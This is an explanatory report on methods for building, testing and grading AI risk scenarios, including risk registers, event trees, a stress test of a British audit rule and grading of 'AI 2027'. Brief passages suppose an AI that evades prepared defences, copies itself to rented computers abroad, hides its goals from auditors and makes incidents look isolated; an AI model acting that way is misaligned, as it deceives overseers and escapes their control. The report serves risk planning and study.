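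Losses vary widely around the annual average of $0.75 billion. In most years nothing happens, but in a very bad one the loss is $200 billion. If each kind of event always costs the same, the standard deviation is about $9.7 billion a year, roughly thirteen times the average. A government could use the average to compare this risk with others, but holding $0.75 billion in reserve would hardly help if C occurred. The average also depends heavily on the rate of C, the rarest event. If the true rate were 0.006, the expected loss would be $1.55 billion, and the underwriters could not determine from any record of past events which rate is right.

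The calculation measures how far the history-only analyst is from the underwriters, who may themselves be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues include random errors in the estimated losses, which make the result less precise but cancel out on average, unlike an error that everyone shares.

They consider one such error, exaggerated fear of extreme events. To correct it, they would keep the writers and the underwriters independent, so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a rate close to zero. In the model, this works if the underwriters become sceptical enough as the stories become more extreme. They assume underwriters behave this way and don't test the assumption on real ones.

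The conjunction error is a particular danger here because Carpenter and colleagues want accounts that are rich in causal detail. An underwriter needs that detail to work out costs, but it could also raise the estimate of how often the event will occur. As a precaution, one group could estimate the rate from a bare description of the type of event while another estimates the cost from the full account. The account then has to be typical of its type, or its cost won't represent the events that the rate covers. Someone also has to check that no two accounts describe the same event, since adding up the losses would count that event twice.

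Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, but one attack may lead to more, and damage to a power grid can disrupt banks. Writers may choose events that resemble familiar ones. A misaligned AI system could also avoid the actions that people have prepared for. This is a reason to keep some scenarios private, though private scenarios are harder for outsiders to check. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible regulation just because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

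The method is likely to be most useful at the start, when analysts have imagined few of the risks. Each later round is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the estimate, or help prevent harm, enough to justify paying the writers and underwriters.

### Breaking a scenario into estimated steps

Risk modelling divides an estimate along the chain of causes, so readers can see which part of a scenario the analyst doubts. An underwriter's single rate for a whole catastrophe doesn't show this. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation, in which analysts map the steps from the source of a risk to the harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. They argue that analysts need both, because estimates miss parts of the risk when there are no scenarios behind them, and analysts can't settle a trade-off with scenarios alone.

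An event tree is one of the simplest tools. It starts with a first event and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. This one follows the software firm's worst branch, with invented numbers:

| Step | Estimate | Frequency of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a serious payment fault | 4 a year | 4 a year |
| Automated tests miss it | 10% | 0.4 a year |
| No reviewer catches it | 50% | 0.2 a year |
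| Monitoring misses it for the first week | 20% | 0.04 a year |

The firm should expect this outcome about once in 25 years. If it costs $30 million each time, the expected loss is $1.2 million a year. The firm can also use the table to value a safeguard. If reviewers missed only a quarter of the faults that reached them, the expected loss would halve, so the firm could spend up to $600,000 a year on better review.

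The 20% for monitoring is correct only if it describes faults that the tests and the reviewers have already missed. If the same AI model wrote the tests and runs the monitoring, it may have the same blind spot in both jobs, and the figure could be 80%. The outcome would then occur about once in six years and cost $4.8 million a year on average. Touzet and colleagues criticise published AI risk estimates for tending to overlook such dependencies. They recommend tools that can include them, such as Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probability of each event depends on others.

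A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the harm back to its possible causes, and shows whether each cause is enough alone or must combine with others. The method suits an outcome that can be reached by many routes, because the analyst has to look for routes that the original story left out.

Most of the numbers will be guesses, so each needs a range. If the firm expects 2 to 8 faults a year and puts the three safeguards' chances of failing at 5–20%, 30–80% and 10–80%, it could have anywhere from 0.003 to about 1 failure a year. The extremes are unlikely, since every estimate would have to be at its limit at once. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range thousands of times and reports how the results are spread. If it draws the values independently when they are linked, the spread will look too narrow. Touzet and colleagues also want analysts to question experts in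 a structured way and check how accurate the experts' judgements are.

Tests of an AI model's capabilities provide only one input to this kind of calculation, such as how many faults an agent is likely to make. Touzet and colleagues say that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring capabilities, and that the scenarios developers and researchers publish usually cover one type of risk and only part of the path to harm. They also distinguish risk models from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A safety case can use a risk model as evidence but doesn't try to cover every way harm could happen.

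Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries all manage risk by combining probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. This partly avoids the dispute about probabilities, because a rule can require protection against a particular accident even if people disagree about how likely it is. Such protection is hard to guarantee for AI, since developers train models on data instead of designing each part and can't fully explain how the result works.

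Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries understand their machines much better than AI developers understand theirs, so a model of an AI risk will depend more on judgement at first, but measurements can soon replace some of its estimates. The software firm could plant known faults in its code, measure within weeks what share its tests miss, and replace the 10% estimate with that rate. It would have to keep estimating how reviewers behave under pressure until it had watched them through a busy season.

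## Using scenarios to scan for risks and test plans

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of change that may matter later. Most of the signs a scanning team collects lead to nothing important, so the team has to pick out the few that would disrupt a plan if they grew.

Suppose a team in a European health ministry read about the Medicare breach in September 2026. The breach was small, involving one AI agent and one statistics portal, but the victim was first notified 83 days after the intrusion, and the ministry's incident plan assumes that developers report problems promptly. The invented four-agency story shows where late notice could lead. The team takes an indicator from that story, the number of days between an intrusion and the first notice to the victim. It then tests the plan by sending a harmless warning to the ministry's public inbox without telling the staff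 who monitor the inbox. If nobody answers for three weeks, the ministry changes the plan and repeats the test.

### The reasonable worst case

Governments do similar work on a larger scale when they compile risk registers. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

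For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after discarding extreme ones. In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which uses a similar method, officials draft the scenario, then estimate its likelihood within five years and the harm it would do, scoring each from 1 to 5. In the register's scenario for river flooding, a two-week flood in a large urban area cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks.

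In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a score of 5 means a chance above 25%. Officials look only two years ahead for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster.

The likelihood score applies to the scenario as written. The register gives a pandemic a score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance, and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The score doesn't cover milder pandemics, so 5–25% is not the chance of a pandemic of any severity.

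Several new entries came from recent events. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and an entry for an attack on water infrastructure after reports of cyberattacks on water companies. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), written for people who keep businesses running in emergencies, cites such additions to argue for scanning. But both additions responded to past events, and scanning is most useful for risks that have not yet produced one.

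### What the register leaves out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the register's rules exclude the AI emergencies a government most needs to prepare for. It objects in particular to the minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, the two-year horizon, and the treatment of AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuous, long-term problem.

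The likelihood rule is probably the least serious of these problems. Mengesha and colleagues mention that some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above 1 in 100,000. The rule excludes such a risk only if officials reject those forecasts, though they may well do so when nobody has a track record of predicting such risks.

The two-year limit applies only to malicious risks, so the objection about the horizon is partly wrong. For accidents, officials look five years ahead, which takes the 2026 edition to mid-2031. In the Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" scenario, AI outperforms experts from 2029. Accidental harm from that AI would fall within the five-year period, but a deliberate attack using it would fall outside the two-year limit, which ends in mid-2028.

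The chronic label matters most because the UK government assesses chronic risks by a separate method, in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that it keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 edition had referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July edition still classes AI as a chronic risk.

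The government has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. The officials responsible for each risk must show how AI could make it worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster. The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. Hospital generators, for example, help in any power cut, whatever caused it. But some responses depend on the cause. Stopping an AI system that has copied itself to rented computers abroad requires legal powers and contacts that preparations for other emergencies would not have put in place.

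The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested a smaller change in 2023. It wanted officials to assess the likelihood of acute risks and also vulnerability to them, including how well existing safeguards and crisis plans work and how quickly a risk could develop. Officials can answer those questions without agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive.

### From scenarios to capabilities

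In capability-based planning, planners go further and ask what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, instead of preparing for the most likely one. For the AI system that copies itself to rented computers, they would ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency should consult, and what law would let the agency order a shutdown.

Mengesha and colleagues built a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, they chose three factors with two possible values, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. They also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment".

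A rater answers three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario. Does the scenario call for this capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts every scenario in which a capability helps at least moderately without severe side effects, while a stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the capability stops the crisis.

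The choice of rule changed one result sharply. Getting institutions to act together ranked near the top under most rules, but under the strict rule it counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI ranked first with 32%. A government that funded only the measures that help in the most scenarios could therefore neglect others that help in fewer scenarios but make the most difference in those.

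These figures illustrate the method but are too weakly supported to guide spending. The researchers did the rating themselves and had time to cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each. They judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, though they admit such judgements are informed guesses where no state has ever acted. They also gave every scenario equal weight, so adding more cyber scenarios to the library would make cyber capabilities look more important.

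Their advice that is easiest to follow also depends least on the numbers. A government can decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether it has working contacts at developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments were still building such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them.

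### Scenarios written by AI developers

Some developers also have to write scenarios. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the part of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI that deals with the most serious risks. It applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. Developers that sign it agree to identify the systemic risks of their models, write scenarios for each risk, and use the scenarios to model and estimate that risk. They decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

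The code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show it by other means.

METR's template *Safety Security Framework* shows how scenarios can fit into a company's safety policy by placing examples next to tests, safeguards and tiers of unacceptable risk. One tier covers models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on their own. A scenario would add who uses that ability and how the harm follows, so testers know what to measure and engineers know which step to block.

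In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed techniques from other safety-critical fields and suggested three that AI companies could use to identify risks: scenario analysis, risk taxonomies, and fishbone diagrams, which sort the possible causes of a problem into groups.

If developers write the scenarios and leave out an awkward one, they may never run the test that would reveal the problem. An outside reader should therefore check the list of scenarios before checking the test results.

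### Testing an audit rule against five futures

A stress test checks whether a plan still works under each of several scenarios. Suppose Britain is considering a rule that every developer earning more than £500 million a year from AI must let an independent auditor examine its safety practices annually. The rule succeeds if an auditor examines the most dangerous models used in Britain early enough for the government to act on the findings.

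The outcomes below are judgements based on the Government Office for Science's five stories for 2030, which exclude British policy.

| Scenario | How the rule performs |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It mostly works. The large developers survive the market fall of 2028, and their models change slowly enough for a yearly audit. |
| Open Frontier | It misses the main danger. Developers that give models away may earn too little to qualify, users can remove safeguards after the audit, and Western rules carry little weight with Chinese suppliers. |
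| Augmented Growth | It works best, because allied countries share safety standards. But developers retrain their models during the year, so findings can go out of date. |
| Transformation Economy | It covers the two American companies that dominate the market, but Britain depends on them and would struggle to penalise them. Open-weight models about 18 months behind still help attackers. |
| Take-Off | It fails. An American partnership controls the best system and gives Britain limited access months later. The system also hides its goals, so an auditor might pass it. |

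The revenue threshold causes the trouble in "Open Frontier", but in "Transformation Economy" the main problem is Britain's lack of leverage. "Take-Off" adds problems of timing and deception. Four amendments address different parts of this:

| Amendment | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select developers by what their models can do, whatever their revenue | Little help | Helps | Little help | Helps partly | Little help |
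| Audit each new model before release | Little help | Helps partly | Helps | Helps partly | Little help |
| Require reports of serious incidents, and let each report trigger an audit | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Little help |
| Bar operators of critical systems from using unaudited models | Little help | Helps | Little help | Helps partly | Helps partly |

Incident reporting helps in four of the five scenarios. People who use AI can report a problem regardless of who built the model, how little the developer earns, or the time of year. Even when the developer is abroad and refuses an audit, other users could use the reports to protect themselves. But reports come too late for the first victims, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Reporting would achieve little in "Take-Off", because the AI makes incidents look isolated and repairs look successful.

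A ban on unaudited models in critical systems would partly fill that gap. It would apply to British operators, such as power companies, so it wouldn't require an American partnership's agreement. A government in an arms race might still waive it.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, gives some independent support for these choices. The experts rated incident reporting and security information sharing as most effective, with 70–91% agreement depending on the type of risk. Third-party audits before deployment received 62–87%. But the experts were rating measures in general, and a highly rated measure can still fail in a particular scenario.

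Each amendment also has drawbacks. If officials select developers by capability, small groups may have to pay for audits they can't afford. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs can favour large established companies and are easy to overlook because they are spread out and appear late.

The Government Office for Science also recommends testing a plan against shocks, meaning unlikely events with large effects. One of its examples applies to the audit rule. Officials expect safety checks on AI to work, but it may prove impossible to evaluate a general-purpose system for every possible use. The audit would then fail even in "Augmented Growth". As a precaution, the law could let auditors approve a model only for named uses.

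### Working back from "Augmented Growth"

Backcasting starts from a chosen future instead of a plan. Suppose Britain wants the shared safety standards of "Augmented Growth", and in particular wants allied countries to accept one another's audits by 2030. The steps read from the future back to the present:

| By the end of | What must be in place | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Allied countries accept one another's audits of the most capable models. | All the countries involved |
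| 2029 | Two countries have audited the same model and settled their differences over the results. | Britain and one partner |
| 2028 | Auditors share a written standard and can examine unreleased models. | Britain and its partners, but access depends on American companies and their government |
| 2027 | British law requires incident reports, and enough trained auditors are available. | Britain |
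| 2026 | One British institution is in charge and has named contacts at each large developer. | Britain |

Working backwards shows that cooperation in the Government Office for Science's scenario depends on dangerous AI incidents having frightened countries. A government can't plan on such incidents and would be trying to prevent them, so it needs another reason for allies to take part, such as lower costs for companies that now face a separate audit in each country. It could also have a draft standard ready, so that it can act quickly if an incident does happen.

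The steps for 2026 and 2027 are worth taking in most of the five scenarios, since they also support incident reporting. The steps for 2029 and 2030 are useful only if allies cooperate. In "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", which share the lowest score for global cooperation, effort on them would be largely wasted. Britain can therefore start the early steps now and wait for evidence before spending much on the later ones.

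### Choosing indicators and triggers

That evidence comes from indicators. For the audit rule, officials could choose four, with invented thresholds:

| Indicator | Threshold | Scenario it points towards | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best open-weight and closed models | Under 6 months | Open Frontier | The revenue threshold |
| The two largest suppliers' share of British spending on AI models | Over 80% | Transformation Economy | Penalties that the suppliers could ignore |
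| Time between a model's first internal use and its public release | Over 6 months | Take-Off | Yearly timing, and the use of AI in critical systems |
| Allied governments using the same audit standard | 3 or more | Augmented Growth | When to begin accepting foreign audits |

"Slow Burn" needs no row, because the rule mostly works there as written. Every other row needs a source for its figure. Officials could estimate the gap between models from public tests, but only the developers know when they first used a model internally, so the law would have to make them disclose the date.

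In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and warn against building a plan around one predicted date. They draw a comparison with military planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely it is, because such events are plausible and would do great harm. Likewise, given a forecast that human-level AI could arrive in 2030, a government would ask what it would need by then, and also what it would need by 2045.

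They also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment. A planner who had assumed slow progress should revise that assumption if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Both triggers are hard to observe. METR's early 2026 suite had no tasks long enough to test the first, and mainly the AI companies can measure how much of their research is automated. Without standard measures, outsiders would have to guess. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop these measures, but expect individual companies to hesitate because of competition and possible regulation.

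The same review warns about "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means after AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads to a meeting and leaves the decision open. Officials could commit in advance to review the audit rule within 30 days of a threshold being crossed, without committing to any particular amendment.

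Different policies also need different triggers. According to Sarma and colleagues, security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but only if the government has already built the programmes that would deliver it, which takes years. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts.

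Sarma and colleagues consider yearly assessments too slow if AI could change society within a few years. In that case, they recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

### How the work goes wrong

Scenarios often go unused because nobody connects them to a decision. Mengesha and colleagues complain that AI scenarios rarely end by stating what a government must be able to do. Sarma and colleagues say something similar about forecasts. Officials who hear that an event has a 20% chance still don't know whether anything they do would change it. It is more useful to ask how the chance differs with and without an audit rule. Whoever commissions a set of scenarios can also name, before the work starts, the document it may change and the official who can make that change.

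Indicators fail when nobody is assigned to read them or when they can no longer measure change. The second problem can arise quickly. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge introduced in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts. Many leading models then clustered in the high 80s, so an official still watching MMLU would have seen little change while AI kept improving. Each indicator therefore needs a person to watch it and a date for replacing it.

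Whole sets of scenarios go out of date in the same way. The American government based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say these scenarios were still shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

Planners can also favour one future without meaning to. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's scenarios to test its strategies. It used only the three with the most capable AI, because it was more interested in how the health system would use advanced AI than in whether such AI would exist. This is a sensible way to study AI in hospitals, and the department added more extreme conditions to each scenario. But it left out "Slow Burn", in which the expected savings may never arrive, and "Open Frontier", in which frequent cyberattacks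 disrupt critical infrastructure. A health strategy that passed all three tests could still fail in either of those futures.

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the country had prepared for a pandemic, but not for one like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Officials had chosen the right kind of emergency but planned too closely around one version of it. The register now uses a scenario with an unknown disease, and according to its guide, the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the scenario's 50%. Planners can therefore test the same plan at 20% and at 70%, and against a disease that spreads before anyone feels ill.

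## Checking past scenarios against what happened

Whether Britain's risk register was right about COVID-19 depends on how strictly we score it. The same is true of any old scenario, so anyone checking one should set the scoring rules before looking at the results.

### Scoring a dated scenario

Working only from the scenario's text, the grader lists its dated, observable claims and gives each one a threshold and a source for checking it. Ideally, someone who didn't write the scenario makes this list on publication day, because a person who already knows the outcome may skip an awkward claim or read a vague one generously. The list should exclude anything that was already true that day.

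A scenario's direction and timing need separate scores. Suppose a scenario has insurers refusing to cover unreviewed code in 2027, and they do so in 2029. The scenario would have helped a firm decide whether to keep its reviewers, but misled a firm deciding when to renew a two-year policy.

If the author gave a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, includes one person's 60% forecast that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36. A single score means little, but an average over many forecasts shows whether someone's probabilities are worth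 using.

The last step is to check whether the scenario was more accurate than a simpler forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario missed by 10.5 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. A simple trend line and expert forecasts from the time are also useful comparisons.

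Vague claims score well under any of these rules. Lifland said on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that statements are more likely to be true if the writer avoids taking a stance, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Sceptical forecasts can be vague too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) deserves credit for offering a rival forecast in advance, but it predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027, and people will disagree about what counts as scary. A grader should therefore report how many claims were too vague to score, because five correct out of five is much less impressive if the text made fifty claims.

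### The record of "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 owes much of its reputation to Scott Alexander, who wrote on Astral Codex Ten, "He got it all right," and immediately listed three exceptions. The table rates those exceptions on direction and timing, and adds one correct prediction.

| Claim | Date in the story | What happened | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
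| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 | Right | About a year and a half off |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 | Right | More than two years off |
| AI-generated propaganda increases | No single date | No such rise by early 2025 | Wrong | |
| AI assistants do paid work | 2026 | Companies were paying for coding agents in 2025 | Right | Close |

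The two events whose dates Kokotajlo got badly wrong both happened sooner than he expected. The last claim fairly counts as correct, since Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, but many weaker products would also have satisfied it. Four claims are too few to give a meaningful percentage. Alexander gave his verdict in a post announcing *AI 2027*, which he had written with Kokotajlo and others, so he isn't an independent judge. It is also hard to tell which correct predictions were surprising without a record of what other well-informed people expected in 2021.

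There is also a selection problem, because readers remember the forecasters who were right. When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced *AI 2027*, they introduced Kokotajlo as someone "whose previous AI predictions have held up well". But if 100 people each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right. Lists that include failures help to correct this. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* also covers Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and marks it mostly false.

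The better remedy for picking scenarios because they succeeded is to check the same person's next predictions. Thousands of people read *AI 2027* before anyone knew how it would turn out, so nobody can have picked it for its success. Its record is therefore better evidence about Kokotajlo's method than the record of the scenario that made him known.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project measures what it calls the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that a quantity is moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, the leading company's value rises from about $300 billion at publication, in April 2025, to $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third.

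| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

In February 2026 the team put the overall pace at about 65%, but that figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where events were mostly on schedule, so the plain average was 75% and the median 84%. The team preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58–66%, because it considers computing power less informative than what AI can do. This reason is sensible, and the choice made the scenario look worse. But the team chose the method after seeing the results, and the same evidence supports anything from 58% to 84%.

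The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction the grader uses. The time horizons METR measured at 80% success were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027. They were growing at 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error. A grader should give priority to the graph, because that is the prediction most readers saw.

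The pace was low for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, mainly because AI Futures Project had set the starting point too high. It explained to a reader that its story came out before METR published its trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which programmers took longer when they could use AI. The team then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the start. This error does not show that progress since early 2025 has been slow.

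An average can also hide two opposite errors. In the comments on a Second Thoughts review of the scenario, a reader said company revenue was running at 80% of the prediction. One of the graders replied that the 80% figure combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuations, which were behind it.

Later in 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%, and it uses 75% to calculate dates. It divides the time from publication to an event in the story by the pace. An event set at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months at 65% and arrive in December 2027. At 75% it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. This assumes a constant pace, but in February the team expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved its estimate for full automation of coding to mid-2028.

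The rise from 65% to 75% may partly reflect changes in what the team graded, rather than events moving closer to the scenario. For the new estimate, the team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions. It also began grading the research speed-up separately for public and internal models. A more consistent method would keep every expired prediction on the list with its final grade and add new ones.

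The pace covers only quantities, which leaves out many of the story's claims. The team judged most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on schedule, but some were easy to get right. It admits, for example, that a long passage about how companies train and instruct their models was already true at publication. The team was unsure how to grade its prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and users were partly responsible. An outside grader might well have counted the prediction as a miss.

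The section on mid-2026 did worse. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the team has seen no sign of either. The leading company was also supposed to be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff by then, and the team doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that standard. The section was closer on Chinese models, which it put about six months behind the American leader. The team cites an estimate of seven months. A percentage can't express the error about China's government, because it concerns a decision, not the speed of a trend.

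Some claims in a scenario may stay ungraded for years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Such claims matter most to people who worry about AI risk, so they can learn little about the dangerous part of a scenario from a good score on revenue and benchmarks.

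Sarma and colleagues call the lack of independent validation a weakness of the whole field, and recommend that researchers systematically compare the predictions of influential models with outcomes. *AI 2027* was checked by its own team, which chose the claims, sources and averages but published its spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the work. The predictions for the end of 2026 offer a new test. They include yearly revenue of $55 billion for the leading company, a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success. The revenue and valuation will be easy to check, but the time horizon may be impossible to check because METR called its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

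### What forecasters expected of the same year

In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast about a year ahead where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
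| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

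The median forecast was almost exact on the first two tests and beat a forecast of no change on all five. The forecasters did much worse on revenue, which many expected to keep growing by two to three times a year. The starting figure they saw was also out of date, but extending the trend would have given too low a forecast even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

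*AI 2027* did better on revenue, predicting $18 billion for the leading company against an outcome of about $20 billion. However, it was published a few months after most of the survey data, and it predicted one company's revenue, while the survey covered the total for three. Both the scenario and the survey overestimated SWE-bench scores and public attention to AI. The *AI 2027* team calls its forecast of public attention its biggest predictive error. Half the people in the survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so both groups probably had trouble judging how much everyone else was thinking about AI.

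Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but the largest error was on the most dangerous subject. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year. Forecasting questions should name a fallback source in case the first one disappears.

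Longer forecasts can fail because one input is wrong. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra once used the computing power that transformative AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. A retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion finds that she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes the same hardware 3.7 times as effective, and the second makes it 243 times as effective. She based the 30% mainly on research on an old image-recognition task, where the easy improvements had already been made. She had said she was least sure of this input. Checking only her final date would have missed both the accurate inputs and the cause of the error.

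AI researchers' survey forecasts of human-level AI can't yet be checked against outcomes, but they can be checked for stability. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. At least one of the two medians must be badly wrong. A date that a scenario writer takes from such a survey is likely to change in the next one.

### Testing a set that makes no prediction

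None of this suits a set of exploratory scenarios. If a set describes five different futures, at least four will not happen, and the authors never claimed otherwise. The grader should instead ask whether events stayed within the range the set covered, and whether the set included the developments that turned out to matter.

To check the range, the grader compares each factor's actual value with the lowest and highest values in the set. The grader then checks whether any scenario matches the actual combination of values, because every factor can stay within its range without any scenario matching the whole. This could easily happen with the British government's 2023 set, which used five of 32 possible combinations. A set that runs from complete stagnation to superintelligence will pass the range check whatever happens, but it won't help anyone choose between plans.

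The 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so a check in 2026 can only be provisional. AI capability is still within their range, but the low end, which the Government Office for Science treated as the slowest plausible progress by 2030, is already out of date. The office defined it as AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight, and in "AI Disappoints" the big developers are only just moving beyond advanced generative AI in 2030. By June 2026, less than three years after setting that range, the office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help.

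The update includes a table that matches each old scenario with its closest successor and explains the main changes:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Changes in score that the office explains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
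| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Replaced by Augmented Growth, with its themes moved to Take-Off | New scenario |

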